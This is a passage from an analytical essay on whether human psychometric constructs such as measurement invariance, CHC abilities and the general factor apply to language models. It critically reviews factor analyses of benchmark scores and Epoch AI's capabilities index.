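where α, the intercept, is the average score of someone whose level is 0. The earlier formulas had no intercept because every test had an average of 0. According to Borsboom and Dolan (2007), in *Theoretical Equivalence, Measurement Invariance, and the Idiographic Filter*, invariance requires the two groups to have the same loadings, the same intercepts and the same variance of the remainders. Suppose a mathematics test made of long word problems has a loading of 10 points in two groups, but an intercept of 50 for native speakers of English and 42 for people still learning it. A learner with an ability of 0.8 will score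 50 on average, the same as a native speaker with an ability of 0. Equal scores then stand for unequal abilities. If the loadings differ, even the gap between two scores means something different in each group.

Measurement invariance is a separate problem from population dependence. The two tests in the example were invariant, because their loadings, intercepts and remainders were the same in both groups, but the factor still vanished. An analyst can also find a factor in both groups and give it the same name even though the tests measure different things in each group.

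Borsboom and Dolan explain why a shared name doesn't show that two factors are the same. They were replying to psychologists who proposed to let loadings differ from person to person, as long as the factors' labels seemed reasonable and the factors correlated with one another in the same way in everybody. Borsboom and Dolan answered that scientists vary enormously in what they find reasonable, so relying on their judgement reduces invariance to whether a test looks right. Requiring matching correlations doesn't help either, because correlations can differ between groups even when the tests measure the same things. Among adults who slowly lose height as they age, height and weight will correlate positively in those who are also losing weight, negatively in those who are gaining it, and not at all in those whose weight merely fluctuates, yet a tape measure measures height in all three groups.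 Likewise, if reasoning and memory correlated differently among models than among people, that alone would not prove that the tests measure something else in models.

There is little direct evidence about invariance between people and language models, and much of it concerns personality. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality inventory 100 times, with its output set to vary at random. One statement, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, loaded 0.60 on open-mindedness in a sample of 470 people, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variance in their answers. In GPT-4 the same statement loaded 0.25 on open-mindedness, which corresponds to 6% of the variance, and 0.24 on neuroticism. The researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time, which left no variance to analyse.

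This evidence is weaker than the two loadings suggest. Sühr and colleagues compared differences between people with the run-to-run variation of a single model, and they acknowledge that treating one model as a population is open to dispute. They also standardized every score to a variance of 1, which makes a loading shrink when the trait varies less, even if answers depend on the trait in the same way. If the variance of open-mindedness across GPT-4's runs were about an eighth of its variance across people, that alone would lower the loading from 0.60 to about 0.25. However, they report that earlier experiments, which created more variety by having models play different characters, also found no invariance.

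A model's average score on a personality test can be close to the human average even when its answers contradict each other. These tests include statements worded in opposite directions, and testers reverse the scores on one set. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to both "is talkative" and "is quiet" therefore scores 4 and 2, which average to 3, close to the human average. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews a study in which three models showed a bias towards agreement of up to 1.5 points. Their answers fell far short of an acceptable fit to the human factor model, even where the usual index of a test's internal consistency looked good.

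*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that failing a test of invariance reveals little about what a language model can do, because the statistics are extremely sensitive to racial and cultural differences and human populations often fail too. This is a fair warning against reading too much into a failure. But if invariance is hard to reach between two groups of people, we have even less reason to assume it between people and machines.

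Psychologists designed the tests behind Hendrycks and colleagues' scores to isolate abilities in people. The scores mean the same thing for an AI as for a person only if the tests isolate the same abilities in models. A puzzle that separates reasoning from knowledge among people may not do so among models, some of which have read thousands of similar puzzles.

Comparisons between models also need invariance, meaning that a test must measure the same ability in the same way in each model. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that gains 10 percentage points in law and loses 50 in chemistry gets about 25 more questions right overall. Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to call that an increase in general intelligence. They conclude that invariance can't be assumed between models that developers have specialised on different data.

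### Factors that recur across countries

The factors found in human test scores don't seem to be accidents of who took the tests. Carroll's datasets came from nineteen countries, and the ADeLe Team cite a 2023 study by Christopher Wilson and colleagues of a children's intelligence test in France, Spain and the United States. It may seem odd that factors recur across ages and places if they depend so heavily on the population tested.

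The same factors can recur across countries because human populations resemble one another. Children in France and the United States share a biology, grow up in broadly similar ways, go to school, and differ from their classmates in much the same respects. The recurrence is good evidence that the factors are not peculiar to one sample, and it gives us reason to expect them in untested countries. But testing more countries would not reveal a capacity that all people share, because that capacity varies little in any of them.

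We also can't infer from this recurrence that machines would show the same factors, since they share neither our biology nor our childhood. The factors may recur because of the tasks, in which case any population of solvers would show them, or because of the people. Human data can't distinguish these explanations, because every sample has consisted of people. Even if every solver needs working memory for a certain task, solvers may not differ in it. If all models had enough working memory, or all had equally little, it would not appear as a factor.

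## Whether scores across language models group into the human abilities

Since 2023, several researchers have built tables suitable for factor analysis, with a language model in each row and a benchmark in each column. If models differ from one another along the same dimensions as people, scores on all the benchmarks should correlate positively, and benchmarks that call on the same human ability, such as fluid reasoning, should correlate more highly with one another than with the rest.

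Researchers have repeatedly found the first property, a positive manifold. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, report 0.73 for 591 models on 12 tests. Kearns (2025), in the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports 0.64 for 4,395 models on 19 tasks. These averages are all higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 found in people. The second property is much harder to find in models.

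### Sorting benchmarks into human categories

Ilić and Gignac made the most direct attempt to find the human grouping of abilities in language models' scores. They started with 3,862 models listed on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and removed apparent near-copies, which left 591. They then assigned twelve tests to four CHC categories, three to each. The fluid reasoning tests were HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short scene), GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), and some elementary mathematics questions. The other categories were quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and domain-specific knowledge, which is closely related to acquired knowledge.

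They predicted four factors, one for each category, with a general factor above them. This model failed because its best-fitting solution gave two of the four factors a negative residual variance, which is the variance the general factor doesn't explain. A variance can't be negative, so the solution is meaningless.

Their published correlations suggest what went wrong. The table below averages these correlations by category, and its diagonal shows the average correlation among the three tests in each category.

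| | Fluid reasoning | Quantitative knowledge | Reading and writing | Domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Quantitative knowledge | | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Reading and writing | | | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Domain knowledge | | | | 0.98 |

If the categories described how models differ, tests would correlate most highly within their own category. Only the domain knowledge tests do. The fluid reasoning tests correlate less with one another than with the tests in any other category. Spearman used a ratio to check whether two groups of tests share the same common factor. For fluid reasoning and domain knowledge, it is 0.74 / √(0.55 × 0.98), or about 1. The knowledge tests therefore share whatever the three reasoning tests have in common, and a separate reasoning factor would explain nothing more.

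Much of the mismatch with the human categories comes from HellaSwag. It correlates at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two reasoning tests but at 0.95 with Winogrande, which Ilić and Gignac classified as reading and writing. Both tests ask for the likelier way to complete a short everyday text, so the format of a test seems to matter more here than the human ability it is supposed to need. The lowest correlation in the set, 0.35, does support the human categories, because it is between two groups of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam, one classified as reasoning and the other as knowledge. But the reasoning questions correlate more highly with a composite of statistics, algebra and econometrics (0.73), which counts as quantitative knowledge, than with either of the other two reasoning tests.

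The problem may be how the benchmarks were sorted into CHC abilities, since nobody designed them to isolate those abilities. Ilić and Gignac concede that their measures of fluid reasoning were "at best, acceptable", and that none was a matrix puzzle, the usual test of fluid reasoning in people. Nine of the twelve tests came from a single exam battery, MMLU.

They then looked for a structure that did fit, and accepted one with a general factor behind all twelve tests and one smaller factor for the reading and knowledge tests together. The general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. To reach an acceptable fit, they also had to let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explain, and they added one of these correlations only after seeing where the structure fitted badly. They got much the same result with two larger selections from the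 same list of language models, but have not tested the structure on a fresh sample.

The merged factor also appears in humans. Reading and domain knowledge correlated at 0.91 in a study of 6,701 schoolchildren that Ilić and Gignac cite. The factor's average loading of 0.50 is similar to the loadings on broad abilities in the Woodcock–Johnson data. So models can show at least one dimension besides the general factor, and it resembles one that psychologists would recognise.

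Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor is intelligence or achievement. Intelligence tests are supposed to present new problems, but language models have trained on enormous amounts of text, so the factor may reflect what the models have learned, as a school exam does. Correlations between scores can't show which it is, because either would produce them.

### Looking for a reasoning factor

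Burnell and colleagues derived their factors from correlations between language models' scores rather than fixing categories in advance. Their data came from HELM, a suite of language tasks, and Burnell, a cognitive scientist, labelled each task with the human ability it mainly tests. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and which together accounted for 82% of the variance.

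Some of the loadings on the reasoning factor fit its name. Two sets of pattern puzzles, which Burnell had labelled as fluid reasoning, load 0.74 and 0.88, and two mathematics benchmarks load 0.96 and 0.86. But the highest loadings, both slightly above 1, belong to a test of social bias and a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A test of classifying comments as toxic loads 0.83, while the two deductive reasoning tasks load only 0.40 and 0.28. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the bias and truthfulness tests require models to reason in the moment instead of relying on stored knowledge, and that the factor may mainly capture inductive reasoning.

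Another possible explanation is that this factor mostly describes the difference between one product and the other models available at the time. Two of the 29 models scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above the average on it, and 23 scored slightly below the average. The two high scorers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, are successive versions of one OpenAI model and together account for nearly four fifths of the variance in the factor scores. They were also the largest models in the sample with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow a user's instructions.

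The statistical evidence was also weak. One common index of fit, which reaches 1 when a statistical model reproduces the correlations perfectly, was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, found similar factors, but it used the same 29 language models.

The language modelling factor has no counterpart in CHC. It comes from tasks that measure how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, which psychologists don't test in people. Models with instruction tuning scored lower on this factor (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on the reasoning factor (0.44). Instruction tuning seems to have made models worse at the task they first learned, and it's hard to think of a similar division among human test-takers.

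In a later, larger study, the tasks that had made up the reasoning factor were spread across several factors. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models from 24 families on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors. They used language models to suggest a name for each factor from the tasks with the highest loadings: general language understanding, entailment and bias, long-document comprehension, instruction following, specialist question answering, social and ethical judgement, precision, and graduate-level reasoning.

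The test of social bias loads 0.73 on the entailment factor, alongside tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another. GSM8K loads on both specialist question answering (0.46) and precision (0.39). The pattern puzzles load 0.42 on graduate-level reasoning and 0.33 on precision. Graduate-level reasoning is the factor closest to fluid reasoning, but it depends too much on knowledge to be fluid reasoning in the psychologists' sense. Its highest loading, 0.68, is for a set of difficult science questions that require a great deal of knowledge, and a trivia quiz loads on it as highly as the pattern puzzles do.

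All 60 models were instruction-tuned, so the sample lacked the variation in tuning that may have produced the 2023 reasoning factor. The new factors were fairly stable within the sample. When Maimon and colleagues left out 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared almost unchanged, and leaving out any one task made hardly any difference. This shows that the grouping doesn't depend on a few models or tasks, but not that the factors are named correctly. Maimon and colleagues themselves say that the analogy with psychological testing is mathematical rather than cognitive.

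### Looking for working memory

None of these analyses produced a working memory factor, and they could hardly have done so with the tests they used. Ilić and Gignac found no memory tests in their source. The long-document factor is distantly related to working memory, since the model has to use information spread over a long input, but its tasks are question answering and summarisation, which fit more naturally under reading in CHC.

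Perhaps the best hint comes from Kearns, which used 19 tasks from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard. A plain factor analysis found a dominant factor and a second one that accounted for 16% of the variance the tasks share. The second factor loaded most heavily on four tasks, including "Tracking shuffled objects", in which several people swap things and the model must work out who ends up with what. People have to hold and update information to do this task. Models can't write out the swaps first, because the leaderboard that supplied the scores takes the answer letter to which a model gives the highest probability. But Kearns describes the factor as covering some of the more challenging tasks, and it may only separate hard tasks from easy ones.

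In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted three tests that psychologists use on people into a benchmark called NeuroCognition and gave it to ten recent models. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid with one cell missing and infers the rules that determine what belongs there. In the spatial working memory test, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens without returning to boxes already ruled out. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, the test-taker matches cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and has to notice from the feedback when the rule changes.

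Adapting the memory test changed what it measures. The models can't carry anything over from one turn to the next, so the researchers gave them the full history of moves each time. The models then didn't have to remember the moves, but they still had to work out from them which boxes were worth opening. Eleven people averaged 0.90 on this test without the history and 0.98 with it, where 1 means finding every token without an avoidable error, so remembering was most of the difficulty for people. Several models scored close to zero on the hardest picture version even with the history. On one picture version, adding a text description of the same information raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. Scores on this test evidently reflect different things in people and in models, so a factor built on them would not be the human working memory factor even if it had the same name.

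The Raven test shows a similar reversal. People in an earlier study averaged 81% on the picture version, while nine people who tried the text version averaged about 44%. The models did better on text. Haznitrama and colleagues treat both versions as measures of fluid intelligence because they think the format of a puzzle shouldn't matter. But if switching from pictures to text makes the puzzles harder for people and easier for models, the scores must also depend on something besides reasoning. For models, that is probably the ability to see what is in the picture, since the researchers found that models sometimes described visual features that weren't there.

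They also ranked the conditions of the three tests by how well people did and compared that ranking with each model's. The rankings for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched the human ranking about as closely as people's rankings matched one another, with rank correlations of 0.72 and 0.79. The correlations for the other eight models were near zero or negative, so those models tended to do relatively well where people struggled.

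Ten models are too few for a factor analysis of the three tests, and the researchers didn't attempt one. They correlated the scores with other benchmarks instead. The average NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks, which suggests that it mostly measures the same thing as those benchmarks. The picture version of the Raven test was the exception, correlating at only 0.09 with the standard average but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of abstract visual puzzles.

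This is the clearest sign in any of these studies of something like fluid reasoning separating from general capability. It is also very uncertain, because the correlation of 0.87 comes from only six models, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99. Since both tests use visual puzzles, the shared ability could be vision rather than reasoning. If the text version of the Raven test also predicted ARC-AGI-2 better than general capability does, that would be evidence for reasoning, but the researchers emphasise only the picture version.

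### One factor, three or eight

The number of factors in these studies ranges from one to eight, and part of the disagreement comes from the statistical assumptions. Maimon and colleagues assumed that their eight factors are uncorrelated, so no general factor can appear above the eight, and whatever all the tasks have in common has to be divided among them. Burnell and colleagues let their three factors correlate and found correlations of 0.43, 0.51 and 0.22. A general factor could sit above those three, much as it sits above the broad abilities in people, so their result conflicts less with the one-factor results than it seems to.

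Haznitrama and colleagues found a single factor when they analysed existing scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those that appear in random data with the same number of models and benchmarks. The factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Greg Burnham, late 2025) reaches nearly the same conclusion by a related method, principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first. Unlike factor analysis, it doesn't separate out the variation specific to each test. Burnham found one large component, a second that was borderline when compared with random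 data, and no others he could distinguish from noise.

The second component is higher for models that are good at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions to reach a goal, and bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. Burnham named it after Anthropic's Claude models. Visual processing is a CHC broad ability, but agentic work draws on many abilities, and nothing in CHC suggests that models good at it should be bad at both vision and mathematics. The component more likely reflects what different companies train their models to do than a human ability.

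Kearns shows that even the units researchers use to express scores can change the result. He started from the idea that the dominant factor in earlier studies might simply reflect a language model's size, measured by its number of parameters, the values set during training. In his own data, a plain factor analysis gave a first factor with 72% of the shared variance, and the number of parameters explained nearly half of the differences in scores on that factor. When he built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, the dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

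But he had made two changes at once. He had also converted the scores to a different scale, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and guessing keeps it from falling to zero. The new score is essentially

log((accuracy − c) / (1 − accuracy)),

where c is the chance of guessing correctly. On a question with four options, a rise from 90% to 95% then counts for more than a rise from 50% to 60%. When Kearns converted the scores but left size out of the model, the three factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly as before. So it was the new scale, and not the allowance for size, that broke up the dominant factor. All three of the large factors in his preferred model still correlate with size.

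Size doesn't fully explain the correlations between tasks either. When he removed the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about what psychologists find in people. His model also predicted results on held-back tasks with a smaller average error than a method based on principal components, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

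### Overall capability or similar benchmarks

These results could mean that models differ mainly in overall capability. More parameters, more data and better training methods tend to raise scores on everything. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If reasoning, coding and knowledge varied largely independently across models, the correlation between categories should be much lower.

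The other interpretation is that the benchmarks are too alike to reveal more factors. Most in the studies above use written questions and answers, and few test memory, speed or perception. Without memory tests, no memory factor can appear, however much models differ in memory. Burnell and colleagues consider this possibility, noting that the HELM tasks were meant to cover many abilities but may measure only three.

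Epoch AI's small gap is weaker evidence for the first reading than it looks, because a wide spread in overall capability can hide other differences. Suppose that a test loads 0.7 on a general factor and 0.5 on a specific ability such as reasoning, and that remainders make up the rest of a variance of 1. Two tests of the same specific ability then correlate at 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74, and two tests of different abilities at 0.49. Now take a population in which general capability has four times the variance and everything else is unchanged. The correlations become

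(1.96 + 0.25) / 2.47 = 0.89 and 1.96 / 2.47 = 0.79.

The gap has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.10, about the size of the gap Epoch AI reports, although the members of this population differ in specific abilities exactly as much as before.

Language models probably do have such a spread. The 29 models in the 2023 study ranged from 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks whose results span a long period show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) explicitly includes time in its analysis of models released from 2019 to 2025.

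It helps to compare models of similar overall standing. Maimon and colleagues describe two models with nearly equal ratings, 1322 and 1316, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The two had clearly different profiles across the eight factors. One pair is weak evidence, but a single ranking would miss this kind of difference.

The two readings are compatible, and the evidence partly supports both. Models share a large common dimension, which persists across very different samples and sets of benchmarks. We don't know how many smaller dimensions lie beneath it, because few studies have included the tests that could reveal them. NeuroCognition is the only study here that tried to add tests of a new kind. Its average score follows general capability, but scores on the picture version of the Raven test depart from it.

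Neither reading gives much support to the idea that models differ along the CHC broad abilities. On the first, models differ along too few dimensions to fit a list of ten abilities. On the second, the differences may exist, but nobody has measured them yet. The smaller dimensions that have appeared, such as next-word prediction and "Claudiness", don't look like human ones. The merged reading and knowledge factor is the main exception.

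Ilić and Gignac suggest that the general factor may reflect a common efficiency in processing information, while Burnell and colleagues suggest that models may share a cognitive structure. The correlations don't establish either explanation, because Thomson's model and mutualism would also produce them.

A better study of the differences claim would compare models at a similar overall level, using several tests for each of several human abilities and presenting the working memory tests as both text and pictures. If the memory tests correlated more highly with one another than with the reasoning tests, regardless of format, that would be good evidence for a working memory factor among models. The study would need scores from many more than ten models.

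## How the structure found among models shifts with time and with the models chosen

Most factor analyses of language models pool all the models in one table, regardless of when they were released or which older models they were built from. Two 2026 studies show what this pooling can hide. One tracks the structure of the scores over time, and the other examines how far thousands of leaderboard entries can count as separate subjects.

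### A general factor that weakens

Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Only 42% of the cells in his table are filled, because early models predate many of the benchmarks and developers stop reporting older benchmarks for newer models. His main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (writing short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance in these models' scores, and the second for 7%.

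Part of the general factor reflects time, since later models are better at almost everything. When Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date, the date explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance. After he subtracted these trends, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. Steady improvement therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't create it. The correction is partial because it can't remove differences between cheap and expensive models released in the same month.

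He then dropped GPQA Diamond, which left 22 models, and analysed four periods separately:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 and early 2024 all developers were building larger models and training them on more data, so scores on every task rose together. Developers then began to specialise. In the last period they introduced reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought (intermediate text that the model reads as input to its next steps) before they answer.

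The last period has only four models, so the first component's 64% share of the variance is very weak evidence that the benchmarks measure something in common. Scores from four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component would take a large share even if the benchmarks were unrelated. With four unrelated benchmarks, its share would average about 60%. Krakauer acknowledges that he can't confirm the second dimension that seems to appear in this period.

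He used parallel analysis to decide how many components to keep, keeping one only if it was larger than 95% of its counterparts in 10,000 random shufflings of the scores. In all seven analyses of the larger groups, the first component passed and the second did not. He could not run the check on the last period because it had only four models.

However, in six of the seven analyses the second component could not have passed, because the sizes of the components must add up to the number of benchmarks. In the main analysis, the first component has a size of 4.50 out of 5, which leaves 0.50 for all the others, but the second needed 1.48 to pass. The check is good evidence for a general factor but provides almost no evidence about whether smaller factors lie beneath it.

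More data support the drop between the second and third periods. It also appears on all five benchmarks, where the share falls from 92% to 77% with seven models in each period. Krakauer argues that this drop must reflect real divergence between models, since a few months leave little time for a trend. His check shows that each first component is larger than chance would produce, but it does not show the same for the difference between them.

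There is also a simpler explanation. If K benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

With five benchmarks, a 92% share for the general factor corresponds to a correlation of 0.90 between benchmarks, and a 77% share to 0.71. If a single ability lies behind all five, halving its standard deviation across the models would lower the correlation by about this much. The models of 2023 and early 2024 varied widely, from Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19, to Claude 3 Opus. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left the easier benchmarks less room to separate models. The general factor may therefore have weakened because the models became more alike in general capability, not because they became more specialised.

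### What remains after the general factor

Krakauer also removed the first component and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks were now negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models trade one ability against another, for example knowledge against writing code.

The subtraction would produce negative correlations even without any such trade-off. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average. A model that is above its average on some benchmarks must be below it on others. Five quantities that have equal variance and always sum to zero have an average correlation of −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, which is almost exactly what he found.

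The remaining correlations could still be informative. MATH correlates with GPQA Diamond (0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53), while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond have a strong negative correlation (−0.80). Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution, and sees a resemblance to the CHC hierarchy. But school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH) would both fall under quantitative knowledge in CHC, and here they are in different pairs. The split could equally be between harder and easier benchmarks. The correlation within the reasoning pair also fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third.

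Krakauer considers his most consequential result to be a rotation, a change in what the general factor weights. When he added models in order of release, the arrival of DeepSeek V3 turned the first component by 6.4 degrees. He links the rotation to models that use tools and chains of thought, but DeepSeek V3 is not a reasoning model. The turn is also small, since the component's weights before and after have a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turns the component by nearly as much, 5.6 degrees, so the result depends heavily on one model.

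He proposes that researchers stop asking whether AI has general intelligence and speak instead of the "Dimension of Intelligence". Different kinds of intelligence, animal or artificial, would then occupy different parts of a space of competences. One of his measures of dimension is

d = (sum of the component sizes)² / (sum of their squares),

which is 1 if a single component carries all the variance and 5 if five components carry equal shares. It rises from 1.19 in the second period to 1.62 in the third. The proposal has the advantage that nobody has to decide in advance how many abilities there are. But d describes a table of models and benchmarks, not any one model in it, and it would rise or fall with the spread of the models just as the first component's share does.

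### Thousands of entries, far fewer subjects

Krakauer had too few models, while *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used 4,287 entries from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, many of them closely related. For each entry, the researchers had right and wrong answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, instruction following, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, "soft" reasoning from several pieces of information, and the mixed tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. They drew a small random set of questions from every benchmark, fitted six factor structures, and repeated this 400 times with new questions.

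The structure they prefer is called a bifactor model. An entry's result on a question is

y = λ₁g + λ₂s + ε,

where g is a general factor behind all the questions, s is a factor specific to the question's benchmark, and the two are unrelated. Two questions from the same benchmark share both factors, so they correlate more highly than questions from different benchmarks, which share only g. A single general factor can't reproduce this difference, and separate, unrelated factors for the six benchmarks would wrongly predict a correlation of 0 across benchmarks.

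The table below gives two results for each structure. Prediction is the chance that, among answers held back from the fitting, the fitted structure gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fit measures how well the structure reproduces the correlations, where 1 is perfect.

| Structure | Prediction | Fit |
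|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated benchmark factors | 0.953 | 0.34 |
| One general factor | 0.915 | 0.76 |
| Benchmark factors below a general factor | 0.938 | 0.80 |
| Benchmark factors free to correlate | 0.731 | 0.80 |
| General plus unrelated benchmark factors (bifactor) | 0.954 | 0.84 |
| General plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.771 | 0.89 |

The bifactor model predicts best, but its lead over six unrelated factors is only 0.001, with a standard error of about 0.01. A small lead is unsurprising because if we know how an AI model did on many mathematics questions, we can predict its answer to another one without knowing that mathematics scores correlate with knowledge scores. The evidence for a general factor therefore comes from the correlations between scores, which the unrelated factors reproduce very badly. The most flexible structure fits the correlations best but predicts much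 worse, which suggests that it is partly fitting noise.

Hardy and colleagues also assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the structures. The bifactor model's fit fell only from 0.84 to 0.80, still above the 0.76 of a single general factor. Nearly half of its advantage over the single factor therefore comes from having extra factors, even when the questions are grouped at random. None of the structures reaches the 0.95 that researchers often require.

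Researchers warn that the bifactor model tends to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and nobody has studied whether it does so with language models.

The 4,287 entries are not independent subjects. Many are fine-tunes (existing models with some further training), merges (models made by combining the parameters of others) or lower-precision copies of a few base models. Testing a hundred versions of the same base model is a little like testing one person a hundred times. Statisticians estimate the effective number of subjects as

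n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of entries, m the number in each family and ρ the correlation between members of a family. If 4,000 entries came from 40 families of 100, and members of a family correlated at 0.8, they would carry about as much information as 50 independent models. A difference between two popular base models could also look like a dimension of ability.

Hardy and colleagues call this problem pseudo-replication. They control for the contributor in their later analyses, but treat every entry as a separate subject when they compare the six structures. The 400 repetitions don't solve this, because each draws new questions but not new families of models.

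The contributor, roughly the account that uploaded the model, explains about 9% of the variance in scores, compared with 4% for the models' architecture and 2% for the type of tuning and deployment. The 9%, which Hardy and colleagues describe as relevant to ranking, is a share of all the variance, including the 43% that comes from some benchmarks being harder than others. Difficulty affects every model alike, so it can't change their average ranking. Without it, the contributor's share is about 15%. After Hardy and colleagues controlled for size and tuning, contributors still explained 3% of the variance in estimated ability. They interpret this as a sign of unrecorded differences in data, computing power and training methods, though the figures can't show causes.

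Scores on the general factor rise strongly and consistently with the number of parameters. Most of the benchmark-specific factors hardly change with size, except general knowledge, which improves with size even after controlling for the general factor. Instruction following depends mainly on tuning, and the choices that improve it tend to go with lower scores on the soft reasoning factor. These smaller factors largely reflect developers' training decisions, more than they resemble a set of human abilities.

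### Why models improve on everything together

Krakauer points out that a positive manifold among models needn't come from a shared ability. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, so the models may have much of the same knowledge and many of the same gaps. They design each model to improve on its predecessors, which makes successive models more like versions of a product than a random sample. They also train towards known benchmarks, while benchmark writers choose questions with current models in mind. None of this has a close parallel in the testing of people.

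Epoch AI's Greg Burnham describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but they improve them all because customers want models that can do many things.

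Burnham takes the second component in his data, which is high for Claude models, as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If scores on it followed the general factor, that would favour the deep world. But Burnham notes that outsiders don't know what is in a model's training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

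### A scale that depends on its pool

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows what happens when researchers turn the general factor into a scale. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, using models that have taken several benchmarks to work out which benchmarks are harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the item response theory that psychologists use for tests. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

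score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. If α is 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%. The procedure estimates C, D and α together by finding the values that best reproduce all the scores, so adding or removing models or benchmarks can change every model's estimated capability.

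The theory offers some protection against this, because if the formula fits the data exactly, estimates of capability don't depend on which questions a tester uses, and estimates of difficulty don't depend on which test-takers answer them. A glossary by Stata, a maker of statistical software, states this condition. Benchmark scores don't meet it exactly. If one model is better at agentic tasks and another at mathematics, a pool with more agentic benchmarks will favour the first, and no single capability number can represent both strengths. Anthropic has applied the same method to a pool that includes many of its own internal benchmarks. According to notes titled *Epoch AI*, the results are not directly comparable with the public index because too little data links the internal and external benchmarks.

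Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, accepts that the index can put models roughly in order but doubts that equal steps on it represent equal gains in capability. The sizes of the steps depend on the formula's assumption that the curve relating capability to score has the same basic shape for every benchmark and can only be shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the index gives only the order of the models.

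People design benchmarks to separate the models that exist at the time. Suppose progress is slowing, but each new benchmark separates models over a narrower range of ability than the last. Scores could then keep rising at the same pace, and if the assumed curves were wrong, the index could show steady progress. The opposite mistake is also possible. Lewis considers some choices of scale harmless. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI changed its units, which matters no more than switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. He also thinks the exact choice of curve would have little effect on the broad trend.

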